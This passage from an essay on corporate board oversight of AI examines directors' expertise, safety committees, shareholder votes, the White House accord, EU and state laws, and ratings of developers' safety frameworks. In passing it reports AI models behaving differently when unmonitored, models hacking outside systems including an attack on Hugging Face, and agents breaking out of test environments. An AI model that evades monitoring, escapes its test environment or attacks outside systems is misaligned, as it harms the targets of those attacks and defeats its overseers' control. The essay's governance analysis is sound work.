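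The matrix doesn't show whether Weeks would. Amazon gives the same tick to Jonathan Rubinstein, who once managed Apple's iPod division, Brad Smith, who led Intuit's move from desktop software to the cloud, and Patricia Stonesifer, who was a senior executive at Microsoft until 1997. They may all have studied AI closely since then. But Amazon cites a career in computer science research for only two of the eight, Andrew Ng and Daniel Huttenlocher.

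Broad categories can also hide the loss of an expert. Two days before the date on Amazon's proxy, Keith Alexander, a retired general and former director of the National Security Agency, told the company he would not stand for re-election. He was very likely the board's strongest expert on security. Without him, the matrix still shows nine directors with experience of managing risk, "including cybersecurity". One of them is Edith Cooper, who led human resources and, before that, various client businesses at Goldman Sachs.

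### Andrew Ng's expertise

Ng is arguably the leading machine-learning expert on any of these boards. He was the founding lead of Google Brain, Google's deep-learning project, and later chief scientist at the Chinese technology company Baidu, and he has written or co-written more than 200 research papers. He joined Amazon's board in April 2024, replacing Judy McGrath, a former chief executive of MTV, according to Associated Press' *Amazon adds AI heavyweight Andrew Ng to board of directors* (2024).

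Amazon says that Ng's experience supports the board's evaluation of developments in AI and its "oversight of related risks". But he is one of only two nominees without a tick for risk management, probably because he has spent most of his career building AI systems, teaching people to use them and helping to start companies that sell them.

Much of that knowledge would help him assess a safety test. He could read the waterworks report without help and would quickly spot a badly chosen comparison or a flaw in the data. But a safety researcher would be better suited to checking whether a model is safe, because safety researchers spend their time on questions that builders of AI can mostly ignore, such as what a model will do for somebody determined to misuse it, or whether it behaves differently when there is no sign of monitoring.

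Ng has also publicly doubted warnings that AI could cause a catastrophe. This doesn't make him a bad choice, since he may be right, and a board whose members all agreed about the danger would overlook things too. But a director's technical knowledge doesn't determine what he will worry about. Zico Kolter and Ng are both prominent machine learning researchers, and they might reasonably look for different things in the same report. A matrix with separate rows for machine learning and AI safety would at least show which kind of expert a board had.

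Like OpenAI's experts, Ng has ties to the industry. He runs AI Fund, which helps entrepreneurs build AI companies, and AI Aspire, which advises businesses on AI strategy. Amazon also discloses that in the past year it paid his education company DeepLearning.AI or its affiliates in the ordinary course of business. The board concluded that the payments were not significant and that Ng is independent. That seems fair on the payments alone, but the independence test doesn't cover the fact that all his businesses do better if companies adopt AI quickly.

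Still, Amazon's board compares well with those of the specialist developers on machine learning expertise. Ng and Huttenlocher, who is dean of MIT's college of computing, are independent directors with full votes. OpenAI's two outside specialists can only observe its commercial board, and the only AI researcher on Anthropic's board seems to be its chief executive.

### The committees that oversee AI

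Amazon also put Ng on a suitable committee. The Nominating and Corporate Governance Committee oversees risks from "responsible AI development and AI governance", which Amazon lists alongside sustainability and its supply chain. It is an odd place to oversee dangerous capabilities, since a committee with such a wide agenda could easily spend its time on other subjects. One advantage is that the same committee recommends new directors, so if its members struggle to understand a report on AI, they can look for somebody who would. A separate Security Committee, which Huttenlocher chairs, oversees the protection of Amazon's systems and data.

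Alphabet set up a Risk and Compliance Committee in October 2025. John Hennessy, the board's chair, wrote that it provides "specialized focus" on changing regulatory and operational risks, and that the board was also evaluating the issues that emerging technology poses. The committee has three members: Roger Ferguson, a former vice chair of the Federal Reserve; Marty Chávez, a former finance chief at Goldman Sachs; and Robin Washington, president and chief operating and financial officer of Salesforce. According to Alphabet, the same three people make up the audit committee, and Ferguson chairs both.

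The new committee may give the three more time for risk, but it has added no expertise on the subject. Chávez comes closest to a technical specialist, with a master's degree in computer science and a doctorate in medical information sciences. Hennessy, who won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, sits with Arnold on the governance committee, which deals mainly with nominations and succession. Alphabet lets any director attend committee meetings, so either could join a discussion of an AI test, but it would still make sense to give one of them a seat on the risk committee.

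The risk committee's access to information looks much better than its expertise. It can investigate any matter with full access to Alphabet's records, facilities and employees, and can hire outside advisers without management's consent. If its members doubted a safety test, they could ask an independent laboratory to repeat it. But Alphabet lists the committee's duties as reviewing, discussing, monitoring and investigating, none of which gives it the power to stop a release. Amazon's description of its committees doesn't include such a power either. The full boards could presumably intervene, as Delaware boards generally can, but OpenAI's committee has more explicit authority over a release than any committee described in Alphabet's or Amazon's proxy.

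At Meta, the full board oversees AI strategy. In a letter to shareholders, the lead independent director, Robert Kimmitt, wrote that this strategy had included investing in talent, developing frontier models and expanding infrastructure. His paragraph on AI doesn't mention the models' safety, though he discusses the safety of young users elsewhere in the letter. In 2025, Meta also created a risk & strategy committee, which looks at business risks and opportunities together. Combining them could make directors weigh danger before they approve a plan, but it could also lead them to treat falling behind a competitor as the main risk.

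### Shareholder proposals and founders' votes

Shareholders have tried to change how these boards oversee AI. Proposal 12 at Alphabet's June 2026 annual meeting concerned the board's oversight of AI. In its *Notice of Exempt Solicitation* (2026), the Toronto-based Shareholder Association for Research and Education (SHARE) urged other investors to support the proposal. Alphabet's board recommended voting against it, saying that the whole board is responsible for AI risk, that committees already cover parts of the subject, and that the directors' "unparalleled technical and scientific depth" made "prescriptive mandates" unnecessary.

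The board does have considerable technical expertise. Google founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin, chief executive Sundar Pichai and Hennessy all studied engineering or computer science. But the board is supposed to supervise Pichai, and Alphabet doesn't count the founders as independent. The board was asking shareholders to rely on its members' expertise, so it could have helped its case by publishing a detailed matrix of that expertise, which would cost almost nothing.

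Most of the other AI proposals at these companies concerned what the technology does. Alphabet's shareholders voted on proposals for reports on AI-generated misinformation and on how the company oversees its use of data for AI. Meta's shareholders considered a similar proposal on data, which the board called unnecessary because the company already had privacy reviews and oversight by its audit & privacy committee. Meta's shareholders rejected the proposals put to them in May 2026, according to Barchart's *Meta Platforms Investors Reject Proposals as Zuckerberg Bets Big on AI*.

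At Amazon, none of the four shareholder proposals in the 2026 proxy concerned the board's knowledge of AI. United for Respect (2026), a group that campaigns for workers, drafted a resolution to raise from the floor of the meeting. It asked Amazon to set up an independent council to review how the company uses AI and robots, including in hiring, scheduling and dismissals. Most of the council's members would be hourly warehouse workers, joined by worker advocates and experts in fields such as civil rights and occupational safety. A resolution from the floor is unlikely to pass, because most shareholders vote before the meeting starts, but this one shows that people disagree about which expertise a company lacks. A warehouse worker may know better than a computer scientist how a scheduling algorithm affects people, though that knowledge would help little in judging a test of a model's hacking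 ability.

Five investor groups, including SOC Investment Group and Oxfam America, also asked Amazon shareholders to vote against Ng, Rubinstein, Stonesifer and the lead independent director, Jamie Gorelick. Bloomberg Government's *Amazon Investors Call For Director Removals Over Proposals* (2026) reports that the groups accused the four of improperly keeping shareholder proposals off the ballot. PRI's *Amazon Vote No on Directors (Jonathan Rubinstein)* also notes that all four were current or former members of the nominating committee. The dispute was about shareholders' rights, but if the campaign had succeeded, Amazon would have lost Ng, its best-known AI expert. Shareholders backed the board and rejected the proposals at the May meeting, according to Barchart's *Amazon.com Shareholders Back Board as Jassy Touts AI, AWS Growth*.

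The Amazon campaign could have succeeded in principle, because each Amazon share carries one vote and a director normally needs a majority of the votes cast. At Alphabet, a Class A share carries one vote, a Class B share carries ten and a Class C share carries none. If Class B shares make up a fraction *x* of the voting shares, their holders have a majority when 10*x* > 1 − *x*, or *x* > 1/11. Class B holders could therefore outvote everyone else with slightly more than 9 per cent of the voting shares, and they would own an even smaller part of the whole company, which also includes the Class C shares.

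Page and Brin hold most of the Class B shares. Mark Zuckerberg controls Meta through a similar arrangement, and Elon Musk has long held most of the votes at SpaceX. At such companies, a proposal that the founder opposes will fail even if every other shareholder supports it. Other shareholders can't replace the directors either, because the founder's votes decide those elections.

Founder control also makes the results misleading. Barchart reports that every Meta nominee won at least 82 per cent support in 2026. But if a founder casts 60 per cent of all votes and supports every nominee, an 18 per cent vote against one of them represents 45 per cent of the votes cast by everyone else. One proposal at Meta was to publish results separately for each class of share, which would have revealed any such opposition. Meta's board opposed it, saying its disclosures were already transparent. Shareholders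 at both Meta and Alphabet also proposed ending unequal voting, and both boards replied that the present structure helps the company in the long term.

A shareholder vote can put pressure on a board even when the board expects to win, and some companies have improved their AI oversight after proposals that received modest support. Much depends on how the large institutional investors vote. Many of them take advice from ISS and Glass Lewis, which have long dominated proxy advice, but Thompson and colleagues report that large investors are now piloting their own AI tools. Such a tool could compare hundreds of skills matrices in minutes, but if it relied on the category labels alone, it would count nearly three-quarters of Amazon's board as able to oversee AI.

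### Listed companies in general

These boards disclose well above the average level of AI expertise. *S&P 500 AI Risk Disclosure Hit 83% in Two Years* (Ho, 2026) cites a finding by The Conference Board, a business research group, that 2.7 per cent of directors at S&P 500 companies had disclosed AI expertise by the end of 2025, up from 1.5 per cent four years earlier. Ho was writing on the blog of a firm that sells AI consulting, so he has an interest in alarming his readers, but the figures are The Conference Board's. If the average board has eleven members, like Amazon's, it would have about 0.3 directors with disclosed AI expertise, and at least seven boards in ten would have none.

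For technology expertise in general, the figure was 51 per cent. Even if every AI expert also counts as a technology expert, only about one technology expert in nineteen has disclosed expertise in AI. A tick under "technology" is therefore very weak evidence of AI expertise. The 2.7 per cent could be too low or too high, since it depends on what companies choose to mention and what they call expertise. Alphabet's description of Arnold shows how a company can leave out a relevant skill.

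The Conference Board also surveyed 130 executives, most of them at US public companies. Only 23 per cent called their board highly fluent in AI, about half called it moderately fluent, and a quarter said it had little or no fluency. Executives have some basis for judging this because they answer the directors' questions, though they may be harsh on the people who supervise them. Only 21 per cent said their company planned to add directors with AI or technology expertise. Ho says most companies are relying on training their current directors.

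The share of S&P 500 companies that describe AI as a risk rose from 12 per cent in 2023 to 83 per cent in 2025, according to The Conference Board. Thompson and colleagues put it at nearly 75 per cent. Ho argues that a company that calls AI a material risk but has no expert director has given shareholders grounds to sue. This goes too far, because Delaware law doesn't require any director to be an expert. He is more convincing when he warns that a board may look negligent if it never discusses a risk listed in its own filings.

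A company can call AI a risk without naming any danger to the public. *Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) examined which of 24 AI risks each company acknowledged, covering the world's 100 largest listed companies and a random 100 of the next 900. The researchers gathered 539 documents, including an annual report from every company. An AI model first classified the disclosures, and people reviewed every classification. The researchers also invited companies to correct mistakes or add documents, but only 16 replied.

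Of the 100 largest companies, 32 acknowledged none of the 24 risks. Saeri and colleagues estimate that 62 per cent of the largest 1,000 acknowledged none, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 54 to 70. These figures aren't directly comparable with The Conference Board's 83 per cent, because Saeri and colleagues used a global sample and looked for particular harms such as discrimination or loss of privacy. They cite earlier research which found that American companies' annual filings mostly discuss legal and competitive concerns. A company that warns investors it may fall behind in AI has disclosed a risk to its profits, which wouldn't count as one of the 24.

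Thirteen of the 100 largest companies, including Alphabet and Meta, develop general-purpose models. Eleven of the thirteen acknowledged that AI can discriminate, but only two acknowledged misalignment, the risk that a system acts against its designers' or users' goals. Four of the 100 companies acknowledged dangerous capabilities, such as an AI system's skill at deception or cyberattacks. In a separate survey by Saeri and colleagues, 272 experts rated the same risks and placed dangerous capabilities among the five most severe. The survey's severity ratings had no clear relationship to how many companies acknowledged each risk.

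The study omits OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the developers that discuss these dangers most, because they were not publicly listed when the team drew its sample in December 2025. A company may also manage a risk well without writing about it. But a board usually decides which skills it needs based on the risks it thinks the company faces, so a developer that has never publicly mentioned misalignment probably won't have a row for it in its skills matrix.

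Saeri and colleagues recommend asking companies to report on a standard set of AI risks, plus those that matter most in their sector and role, and what they are doing about each. It would be easy to add a question about which directors can judge whether the measures work. The researchers take some encouragement from the United Kingdom's requirement that listed companies report their emissions, after which those companies cut emissions by about 8 per cent relative to European peers. Disclosure of board skills would probably have a weaker effect, because it is harder to agree on whether a director such as Wendell Weeks understands AI than on how much carbon dioxide a company emits.

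## What pledges, laws and safety ratings ask of AI developers' boards

Three of the listed companies pledged on 29 September 2026 to do more about board oversight of AI than any securities rule requires. The chief executives of Google and Meta signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, as did Elon Musk for xAI. It was also signed by Dario Amodei of Anthropic, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia and Donald Trump. Under the accord, each company is supposed to have an independent board committee oversee its safety controls. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the same White House meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

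"Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI, and he ordered federal agencies to adopt the name the same day. The companies seem to have written much of the accord themselves. Gold (2026), in *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge*, traces the accord to a state dinner the week before. Mark Zuckerberg sat next to House Speaker Mike Johnson, and they discussed concerns about AI regulation. Zuckerberg later sent other executives a draft, according to NDTV's *How State Dinner Chat Led To Big Tech's New AI Pact* (2026).

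### The accord's four layers

The text takes up a single page. webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) gives the fullest account of the "four layers of controls and audits" that each company is to set up:

1. Internal controls that monitor what models can do and whether they are aligned, during training and after deployment. These cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and models that break into other systems.
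2. An internal team that checks whether the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator that makes the same check.
4. An independent committee of the board that oversees all this, receives reports from the people running the controls and from both sets of auditors, and ensures that the company fixes whatever they find.

The board committee could leave directors better informed. Suppose Larkfield, the invented developer from the first section, had signed the accord. Its engineers filed an alarming test result as exploratory, so the directors read only that the model had passed every required evaluation. Under the accord, the directors would also hear from an internal team and an outside auditor responsible for checking the testing, and either might mention the misfiled result.

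The accord does much less to give directors expertise and power. Neither webindia123 nor Business Standard, both of which cover the text in detail, mentions a requirement for what committee members must know, a duty to publish the committee's findings, or a rule about who decides on a release. Suppose Larkfield's committee hears about the test on Tuesday, and management proposes a filter that cuts off very long conversations. The committee has to ensure that the company fixes the problem, but its members may not know enough to judge whether attackers could get round the filter by splitting one long conversation into ten short ones.

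It is also unclear from either account of the text whether the model's release would have to wait for the fixes. A duty to ensure that problems get fixed seems to imply some power to hold a model back, since a committee can't ensure much if management may release the model regardless. But Larkfield's managers could argue that fixing a problem three weeks after the release would also satisfy the duty.

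Nobody can enforce the accord in court. Trump called it "morally binding", but the White House announced no enforcement mechanism (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). According to Business Standard, the accord sets up no common auditor or shared method of testing, although the companies agreed to meet regularly to work out standards. The people involved disagree about how much they have achieved. Amodei called the accord only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

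On 3 December, administration officials met the six companies and set dates. Each company is to form its internal team and hire its outside auditor by the end of 2026. By 31 January 2027, each "will aim to" have an independent board committee meet to review its compliance with the accord, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*.

Under these dates, a company that has no suitable committee yet will hire its auditor about a month before the committee first meets, so its managers will presumably choose the firm that checks their own work. For financial audits, US securities law instead makes a listed company's audit committee responsible for hiring the accountants. "Review compliance" is also a narrower task than ensuring that the company fixes problems, though the White House may just have been summarising.

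No signatory seems to have announced which of its committees will do the job, but most have an obvious candidate:

- OpenAI has its Safety and Security Committee (SSC), which belongs to the Foundation's board rather than the commercial company's.
- Anthropic has the two-person safety and risk committee that it disclosed in its prospectus.
- Alphabet has its Risk and Compliance Committee.
- Meta could choose either its risk & strategy committee or its audit & privacy committee.

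The position at SpaceX, which owns xAI, and at Nvidia is harder to guess. A company could keep this part of its promise by adding a sentence to an existing committee's charter, without appointing anyone who knows more about AI than the current members.

### European and state law

The accord's signatories accepted that governments might one day turn its measures into law. The European Union already has rules that affect boards. Its AI Act puts duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risks", roughly the severe, large-scale dangers that frontier safety frameworks address. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) explains that a developer can show compliance by signing the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI and giving the EU's AI Office a framework that meets the Code's criteria.

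The Code's chapter on safety and security requires developers to assign responsibility for these risks at every level of the company. A developer can assign oversight to a committee, such as a risk or audit committee, of the "management body in its supervisory function", a term used in European bank regulation for the directors who supervise the executives. It may instead choose a suitable independent council outside the board. The Code separates oversight from the executives responsible for the risks and from a senior executive who monitors them. That senior executive must not run the business lines that create the risks. The management body must also oversee whether all these people have enough staff, money, information and computing power.

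This is more precise than the accord, particularly about resources, but the Code sets no standard for what the committee's members must know about AI. The public also sees less than the regulator, because a developer has to publish only a summary of its framework, and only where that is necessary to assess or reduce the risks. The Code also doesn't cover every developer. Meta refused to sign it in July 2025, so it has to show by other means that it complies with the Act.

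California relies more on publication. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) requires developers of frontier models to publish and follow a framework if their annual revenue exceeds $500 million. The framework must describe, among other things, the internal governance practices that make sure the company carries out its safety processes. A developer could meet this requirement by describing either a board committee of specialists or a vice president's review of each test.

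SB 53 is also more specific than most AI rules about what directors must be told. A large developer must give employees who work on severe risks a way to report dangers anonymously, and must share those reports and its responses with its officers and directors at least once a quarter. If a report accuses a director, the company doesn't have to share it with that director.

This could have mattered at OpenAI. On the day of the accord, Basu notes, the New York Times reported that OpenAI's executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before its models began hacking outside systems. If an employee sent such a warning through the anonymous channel, the directors should receive it within about three months. That would be soon enough for a weakness that lasts half a year, but far too slow for the summer of 2026, when the attack on Hugging Face came about two weeks after staff linked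 suspicious activity to an evaluation. The directors would still have to recognise which of several warnings was serious.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Amendments brought it close to California's law. Like that law, it requires large developers to publish a framework that covers internal governance, but it does not require a board committee or any expertise among directors.

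California can fine a developer up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, although Stelling and colleagues note that the law is unclear about what counts as a violation. Because the law holds companies to their promises without specifying what they must promise, it will tend to encourage vague ones. If a company promises that two directors with experience of testing dangerous capabilities will review every release, it may soon be in breach if one of them resigns. A company that promises only "appropriate board oversight" will probably never be in breach.

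### What developers' own frameworks promise about boards

State law mostly holds companies to the commitments they choose to write, so the content of those commitments matters. In a study published in December 2025, Stelling and colleagues at the French nonprofit SaferAI scored twelve developers' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. On each criterion, a framework scored 0 per cent if it didn't mention the practice, 10 for a bare reference, 25 for limited information, and so on up to 100 for an exemplary commitment. Anthropic had the highest overall score, 34 per cent, and the Canadian developer Cohere had the lowest, 8 per cent.

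One criterion was whether a committee of the board oversees risk. The scores were very uneven:

- OpenAI scored 90 per cent. Its framework gives the SSC sight of the company's processes and the right to demand reports. Where necessary, the board can reverse a decision or order a different course.
- Naver, a South Korean internet company, also scored 90. Its framework has the board, or the board's risk management committee, make the final decisions.
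- Anthropic scored 25. Its board approved the company's policy and received reports on models' capabilities and safeguards, but the policy designated no risk committee.
- The other nine, who include Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and Nvidia, scored 10 or less. In most cases, the chief executive kept wide discretion over whether to go ahead with a model.

Taken literally, the wording behind the two top scores gives Naver's board approval power and OpenAI's board override power. Treating these as equally good, as the criterion does, is defensible if the aim is to find out whether a board has any documented role, but it hides a difference that matters whenever directors are slow or badly informed.

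Naver's result also shows that a score for board oversight means little by itself. Naver scored only 10 per cent on a separate criterion for how well the framework provides for reporting risks to senior managers and the board. Its directors make the final decision, but the framework includes almost no commitments about what they must be told first. Anthropic scored 75 per cent for reporting but only 25 for the board's role. It also scored 75 for having an oversight body outside the board, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a criterion on which ten of the twelve companies scored zero. An outsider would probably do better to trust Anthropic's arrangements than Naver's, despite the lower score for Anthropic's board.

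The study states that its scores are based only on the companies' frameworks, taken at face value, so a company with good practices but a thin framework scores badly. Alphabet may be an example. Google DeepMind's framework refers only to "appropriate corporate governance bodies", yet Alphabet has a board committee that can investigate any matter with full access to the company's records. Outsiders don't know how much that committee looks at DeepMind's models, but a framework could explain this.

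The paper also scores whether a commitment exists, not how good it is. It gives the example of a company that earns a high score for promising outside audits and then picks auditors with too little expertise or independence. A company could do the same with its directors. OpenAI's score of 90 per cent would not change if two people with no AI expertise replaced Kolter and Christiano on the SSC.

The scores also involve judgement. One researcher first assessed all the governance criteria, and two others then checked the scores for consistency. SaferAI also helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third overall. The authors disclose this and have published their reasons for all 780 scores, so readers can check for favouritism.

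The study also scored companies on internal and external audit, which correspond roughly to the accord's internal team and outside auditor. On internal audit, OpenAI, Meta and Nvidia scored zero, Google DeepMind and xAI scored 10 per cent, and Anthropic scored 25 per cent. Most of the accord's signatories therefore agreed to something that their published frameworks barely mentioned. Anthropic scored 75 per cent on external audit, but its policy limited that audit to whether the company had followed its procedures, not whether the safeguards worked. None of the twelve companies promised to let outside evaluators write their reports without interference, so a board committee that receives an auditor's report might want to ask whether the company changed it.

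### Revised frameworks and other ratings

Several frameworks have changed, which complicates the comparison. The researchers scored version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, from May 2025. In version 3, from February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause on its own if its safeguards were inadequate. The new version also requires the board and the trust to approve certain risk reports, and Anthropic has since disclosed its board's safety and risk committee. Anthropic's 25 per cent score for board oversight might well rise if the researchers scored it again, even though its policy is now less demanding in another respect.

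xAI and Google DeepMind revised their frameworks while the study was under way. In February 2025, xAI committed itself to having outsiders test its safeguards. By August, it was saying only that it "may" give outside testers and government agencies access to fuller versions of its publications, and it had changed "would" to "may" in several other places. It had also removed specific danger thresholds that appeared in its draft. Grok 4, which xAI released that July, had scored above the draft's thresholds on tests of hacking ability. Stelling and colleagues are careful here, since a company can simplify a document without changing what it does. But xAI gave no reasons for the changes, whereas Anthropic explained its own at length. OpenAI has left its main framework as it was in April 2025 and added the second policy described earlier.

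The best-known rating of AI developers, the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, covers far more than frameworks. Stelling and colleagues describe it as having 33 indicators in six domains, and it includes safety research and the documents that companies publish with their models. The two ratings can therefore rank companies differently. The Index places Google DeepMind above Meta, while SaferAI's study puts Meta ahead by 21 per cent to 20. In its 2025 editions, the Index treated a company's legal structure and whistleblowing policies as part of governance. A trust like Anthropic's could earn credit there, but no separate indicator covered what directors know.

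So neither rating gives a board a reason to recruit an AI specialist. This is a missed opportunity, because companies seem to care about these scores. A list of 65 criteria could easily include whether the framework names a director who can judge a dangerous-capability test, and the answer would at least be easier to verify than most.

### The proposal for investors

In December 2025, the SEC's Investor Advisory Committee recommended that listed companies define AI in their disclosures, describe how their boards oversee the company's use of it, if at all, and report separately on its material effects on their operations and customers. The committee speaks for investors, and the SEC is free to reject its advice.

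The phrase "if it does" is useful for board oversight because a company that had never given its directors a role would have to say so or leave a conspicuous blank. But the panel asked how oversight is organized, such as which committee is responsible, and not what skills the committee's members have. Amazon could answer by naming its Nominating and Corporate Governance Committee without revealing whether Andrew Ng was the only member who could follow a technical report.

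Little came of the recommendation. Atkins preferred to rely on existing rules, and the SEC's proposals in 2026 mostly cut requirements. The table sets the recommendation beside the pledge and the laws:

| Measure | Does it reach the board? | Does it cover directors' competence? | What must the public see? |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House Accord | Yes, through an independent committee | No | No reports from the committee |
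| EU Code of Practice | Yes, through a committee or an independent council | No | A summary of the framework, where necessary |
| SB 53, California | Partly, through quarterly reports of employees' warnings | No | The framework, including internal governance |
| RAISE Act, New York | Only if the company's framework gives the board a role | No | The framework, including internal governance |
| Investor Advisory Committee | Yes, through disclosure of how the board oversees AI | No | A description in company filings, if the SEC had agreed |

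The third column is the same in every row. Lawmakers and companies have agreed fairly easily that someone on the board should oversee AI, but none of these texts addresses whether that person would understand what they were overseeing.

### Should rules cover competence?

The first argument for a rule is that companies can easily change what they have promised. xAI weakened its framework within six months, and a voluntary commitment to appoint specialist directors could be dropped just as quietly. Stelling and colleagues also found that developers fell furthest short of one another's best practice in governance. A company that copied the strongest governance commitment from each of its rivals would score 75 per cent, against a median of 20. They suggest that the problem may be adoption, since banks, airlines and nuclear operators have long had risk committees and internal auditors. If so,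 a legal requirement could get AI companies to use practices that already exist.

Ellen Aprill, a specialist in nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that outsiders struggle to judge a company's governance because companies have to disclose so little about it. Companies also have an incentive to be vague, because the one that describes its directors' duties most precisely takes on the most legal risk. If a rule required every large developer to answer the same question, a frank answer would no longer put one company at a disadvantage.

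Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center told NPR, in remarks that Duball quotes, that only robust legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the dangers. On this view, adding a specialist to a board that the founder controls is a distraction. Pascal may be right that liability would do more, but the two measures are compatible. A company that had to pay for the harm its models cause would have a much stronger reason to want directors who could foresee that harm.

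The case for leaving the matter to companies is also respectable. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) calls the accord in many ways a positive step towards a standard for self-regulation, but accepts that it leaves questions open. Zuckerberg similarly told reporters that the whole industry could agree to it. Six competitors agreed on a page of commitments in about a week, while Congress has tried for years to pass a general law on AI safety without success.

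Legislation may also become outdated. Mike Johnson said in September that advances in AI had "rendered obsolete" a House task force's report on the technology that was less than two years old. A legal definition of an AI expert written in 2024 might have stressed knowledge of chatbots and biased algorithms, which would have been little help in overseeing agents that break out of test environments. A bad definition could be worse than none if it excluded people with relevant expertise. If the law required a degree in computer science, for example, a chemist such as Frances Arnold could not qualify as an expert, even for tests involving pathogens.

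People who are both expert and independent are also in short supply. If each of the accord's six signatories put two safety specialists on its committee, they would need twelve. Strict rules on both competence and independence could leave companies with very few candidates, and could keep more government evaluators from their work, as Christiano's appointment did.

Trump made a cruder argument for self-policing when he said that it is very hard for outsiders to "get into these models" because "they're very complex". That is true, but directors face the same difficulty. If the models are too complex for a regulator, they are presumably also too complex for a director who is a retired finance chief and reads about them four times a year. Yet the accord makes a committee of such directors the last of its four safeguards.

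The objections are much weaker against a disclosure rule than against a rule that tells companies whom to appoint. A disclosure rule would require a company to name the members of its AI committee who can judge a safety test and describe their relevant experience, or say that no member can. The rule would still have to define that ability, but a loose definition would do less damage because readers could judge the experience for themselves. Arnold could qualify for one kind of test and Ng for another. A company with no qualified member could keep its current directors and say which advisers they rely on.

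Each of the accord's signatories must choose its committee's members before the committee meets, which is due to happen by the end of January 2027. The company could publish their names and relevant experience the day it chooses them, without waiting for a law to require it. The disclosure would take up perhaps a page.

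## The US proposal to disclose directors' cybersecurity expertise

A rule requiring companies to disclose which directors understand AI would resemble the existing rule for financial experts and the cybersecurity rule that the SEC proposed in 2022 and dropped in 2023. Lawyers advising boards now cite some of the objections to the cybersecurity proposal as reasons not to recruit an AI expert.

### The accounting rule

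The energy trader Enron collapsed in late 2001 after using off-the-books partnerships to hide its debts. Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act the following summer, and section 407 of the Act led the SEC to require companies to name a financial expert or explain why they have none.

The rule would not have revealed a lack of expertise at Enron, where an accounting professor chaired the audit committee. It also defines expertise broadly. A former chief executive can qualify by having supervised a finance chief, without ever having prepared accounts.

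That breadth seems to matter to investors. DeFond, Hann and Hu (2005), in *Does the Market Value Financial Expertise on Audit Committees of Boards of Directors?*, measured how share prices moved in the days around announcements that an outside director was joining an audit committee. Prices rose on average when the director had a background in accounting, but did not react when the director's financial expertise came from running or supervising businesses. The appointments dated from before the rule took effect, so the study can't show whether disclosure improved anything, and share prices reflect only what investors expect. Still, a label that covers both groups hides the difference between them, and an AI rule that counted everyone who had managed engineers as an expert would have the same fault.

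### What the SEC proposed in March 2022

The SEC (2022) worried that investors heard about cyberattacks late and learned little about who was supposed to prevent them. In 2020, companies took 44 days on average to discover a breach and another 53 to disclose it. Most companies that disclosed an incident in 2021 did not describe how they oversaw cybersecurity risks.

The part of the proposal about directors was Item 407(j). If any director had expertise in cybersecurity, the company would have to name that director and fully describe the expertise, both in its annual report and in the proxy statement for a vote on directors. The SEC chose not to define expertise, because jobs in the field vary so much. It listed three things for companies to consider:

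- work experience, for example as an information security officer, a security engineer or the manager of a team that responds to attacks;
- a degree or certification in cybersecurity;
- other knowledge, skills or background, for example in security policy, risk management or business continuity planning.

The last of these is very broad. Suppose a bank has one director who spent ten years removing intruders from computer networks, and another who chaired a risk committee that heard about security twice a year. The bank might well name both. But it would have to describe what each had done, so readers could see a difference that two ticks in a skills matrix would not show.

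The proposal was weaker than the accounting rule in one respect, because a company with no cybersecurity expert on its board would not have had to say so. The SEC asked the public whether it should require such a statement. As drafted, the rule left investors to notice when the disclosure was missing. They might have been able to, since the SEC also wanted companies to tag the disclosure so that computers could compare it across thousands of filings.

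The proposal also protected the experts companies named. Section 11 of the Securities Act lets investors sue over false statements in the documents a company files to sell shares, and an expert who vouches for part of those documents can be liable for that part. Under Item 407(j), being named by the company would not by itself make a director an expert for that or any other legal purpose. Nor would it add to that director's duties or reduce those of the other directors. JD Supra's *Proposed SEC Cybersecurity Rules* (2022) points out that financial experts on audit committees already had this protection. The SEC hoped the protection would reassure security specialists who were thinking of joining a board.

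### Why the final rule left it out

The SEC adopted its cybersecurity rules on 26 July 2023 by three votes to two, according to Gibson Dunn's *SEC Adopts New Rules on Cybersecurity Disclosure for Public Companies* (2023). The final rules left out the proposed Item 407(j), which would have required companies to disclose directors' cybersecurity expertise. National Law Review's *SEC Adopts Final Cybersecurity Risk Management and Incident Disclosure Regulations* attributes the removal to objections in the public comments. Politics doesn't explain the removal well, since both the proposal and the final rules passed on party lines with the same party in the majority.

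IR Magazine's *SEC adopts cyber-security rules without director expertise element* (2023) quotes the SEC's two reasons for dropping the proposal. The SEC said that managers design and run most of a company's security, and that directors with broad skills in risk and strategy often oversee them effectively "without specific subject matter expertise".

The final rules do require a company to describe how its board oversees cybersecurity risks and what role management plays in assessing and handling them, including the relevant expertise of the managers responsible. An investor can therefore learn that the head of security has 20 years' experience, but not whether any director knows enough to recognize that person's mistakes. This is consistent with the SEC's view that managers, rather than directors, need the expertise.

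Taken alone, though, the SEC's reasoning would also rule out the financial expert, because finance chiefs prepare the accounts and a generalist director can question them. A better distinction between the two fields is who gains from a misleading report. Executives may benefit from flattering accounts because their pay and jobs depend on the company's results, so an audit committee needs somebody who can spot misleading figures. Executives gain nothing from a successful cyberattack. They may be tempted to spend too little on security or play down a breach, but their interests mostly align with the directors'.

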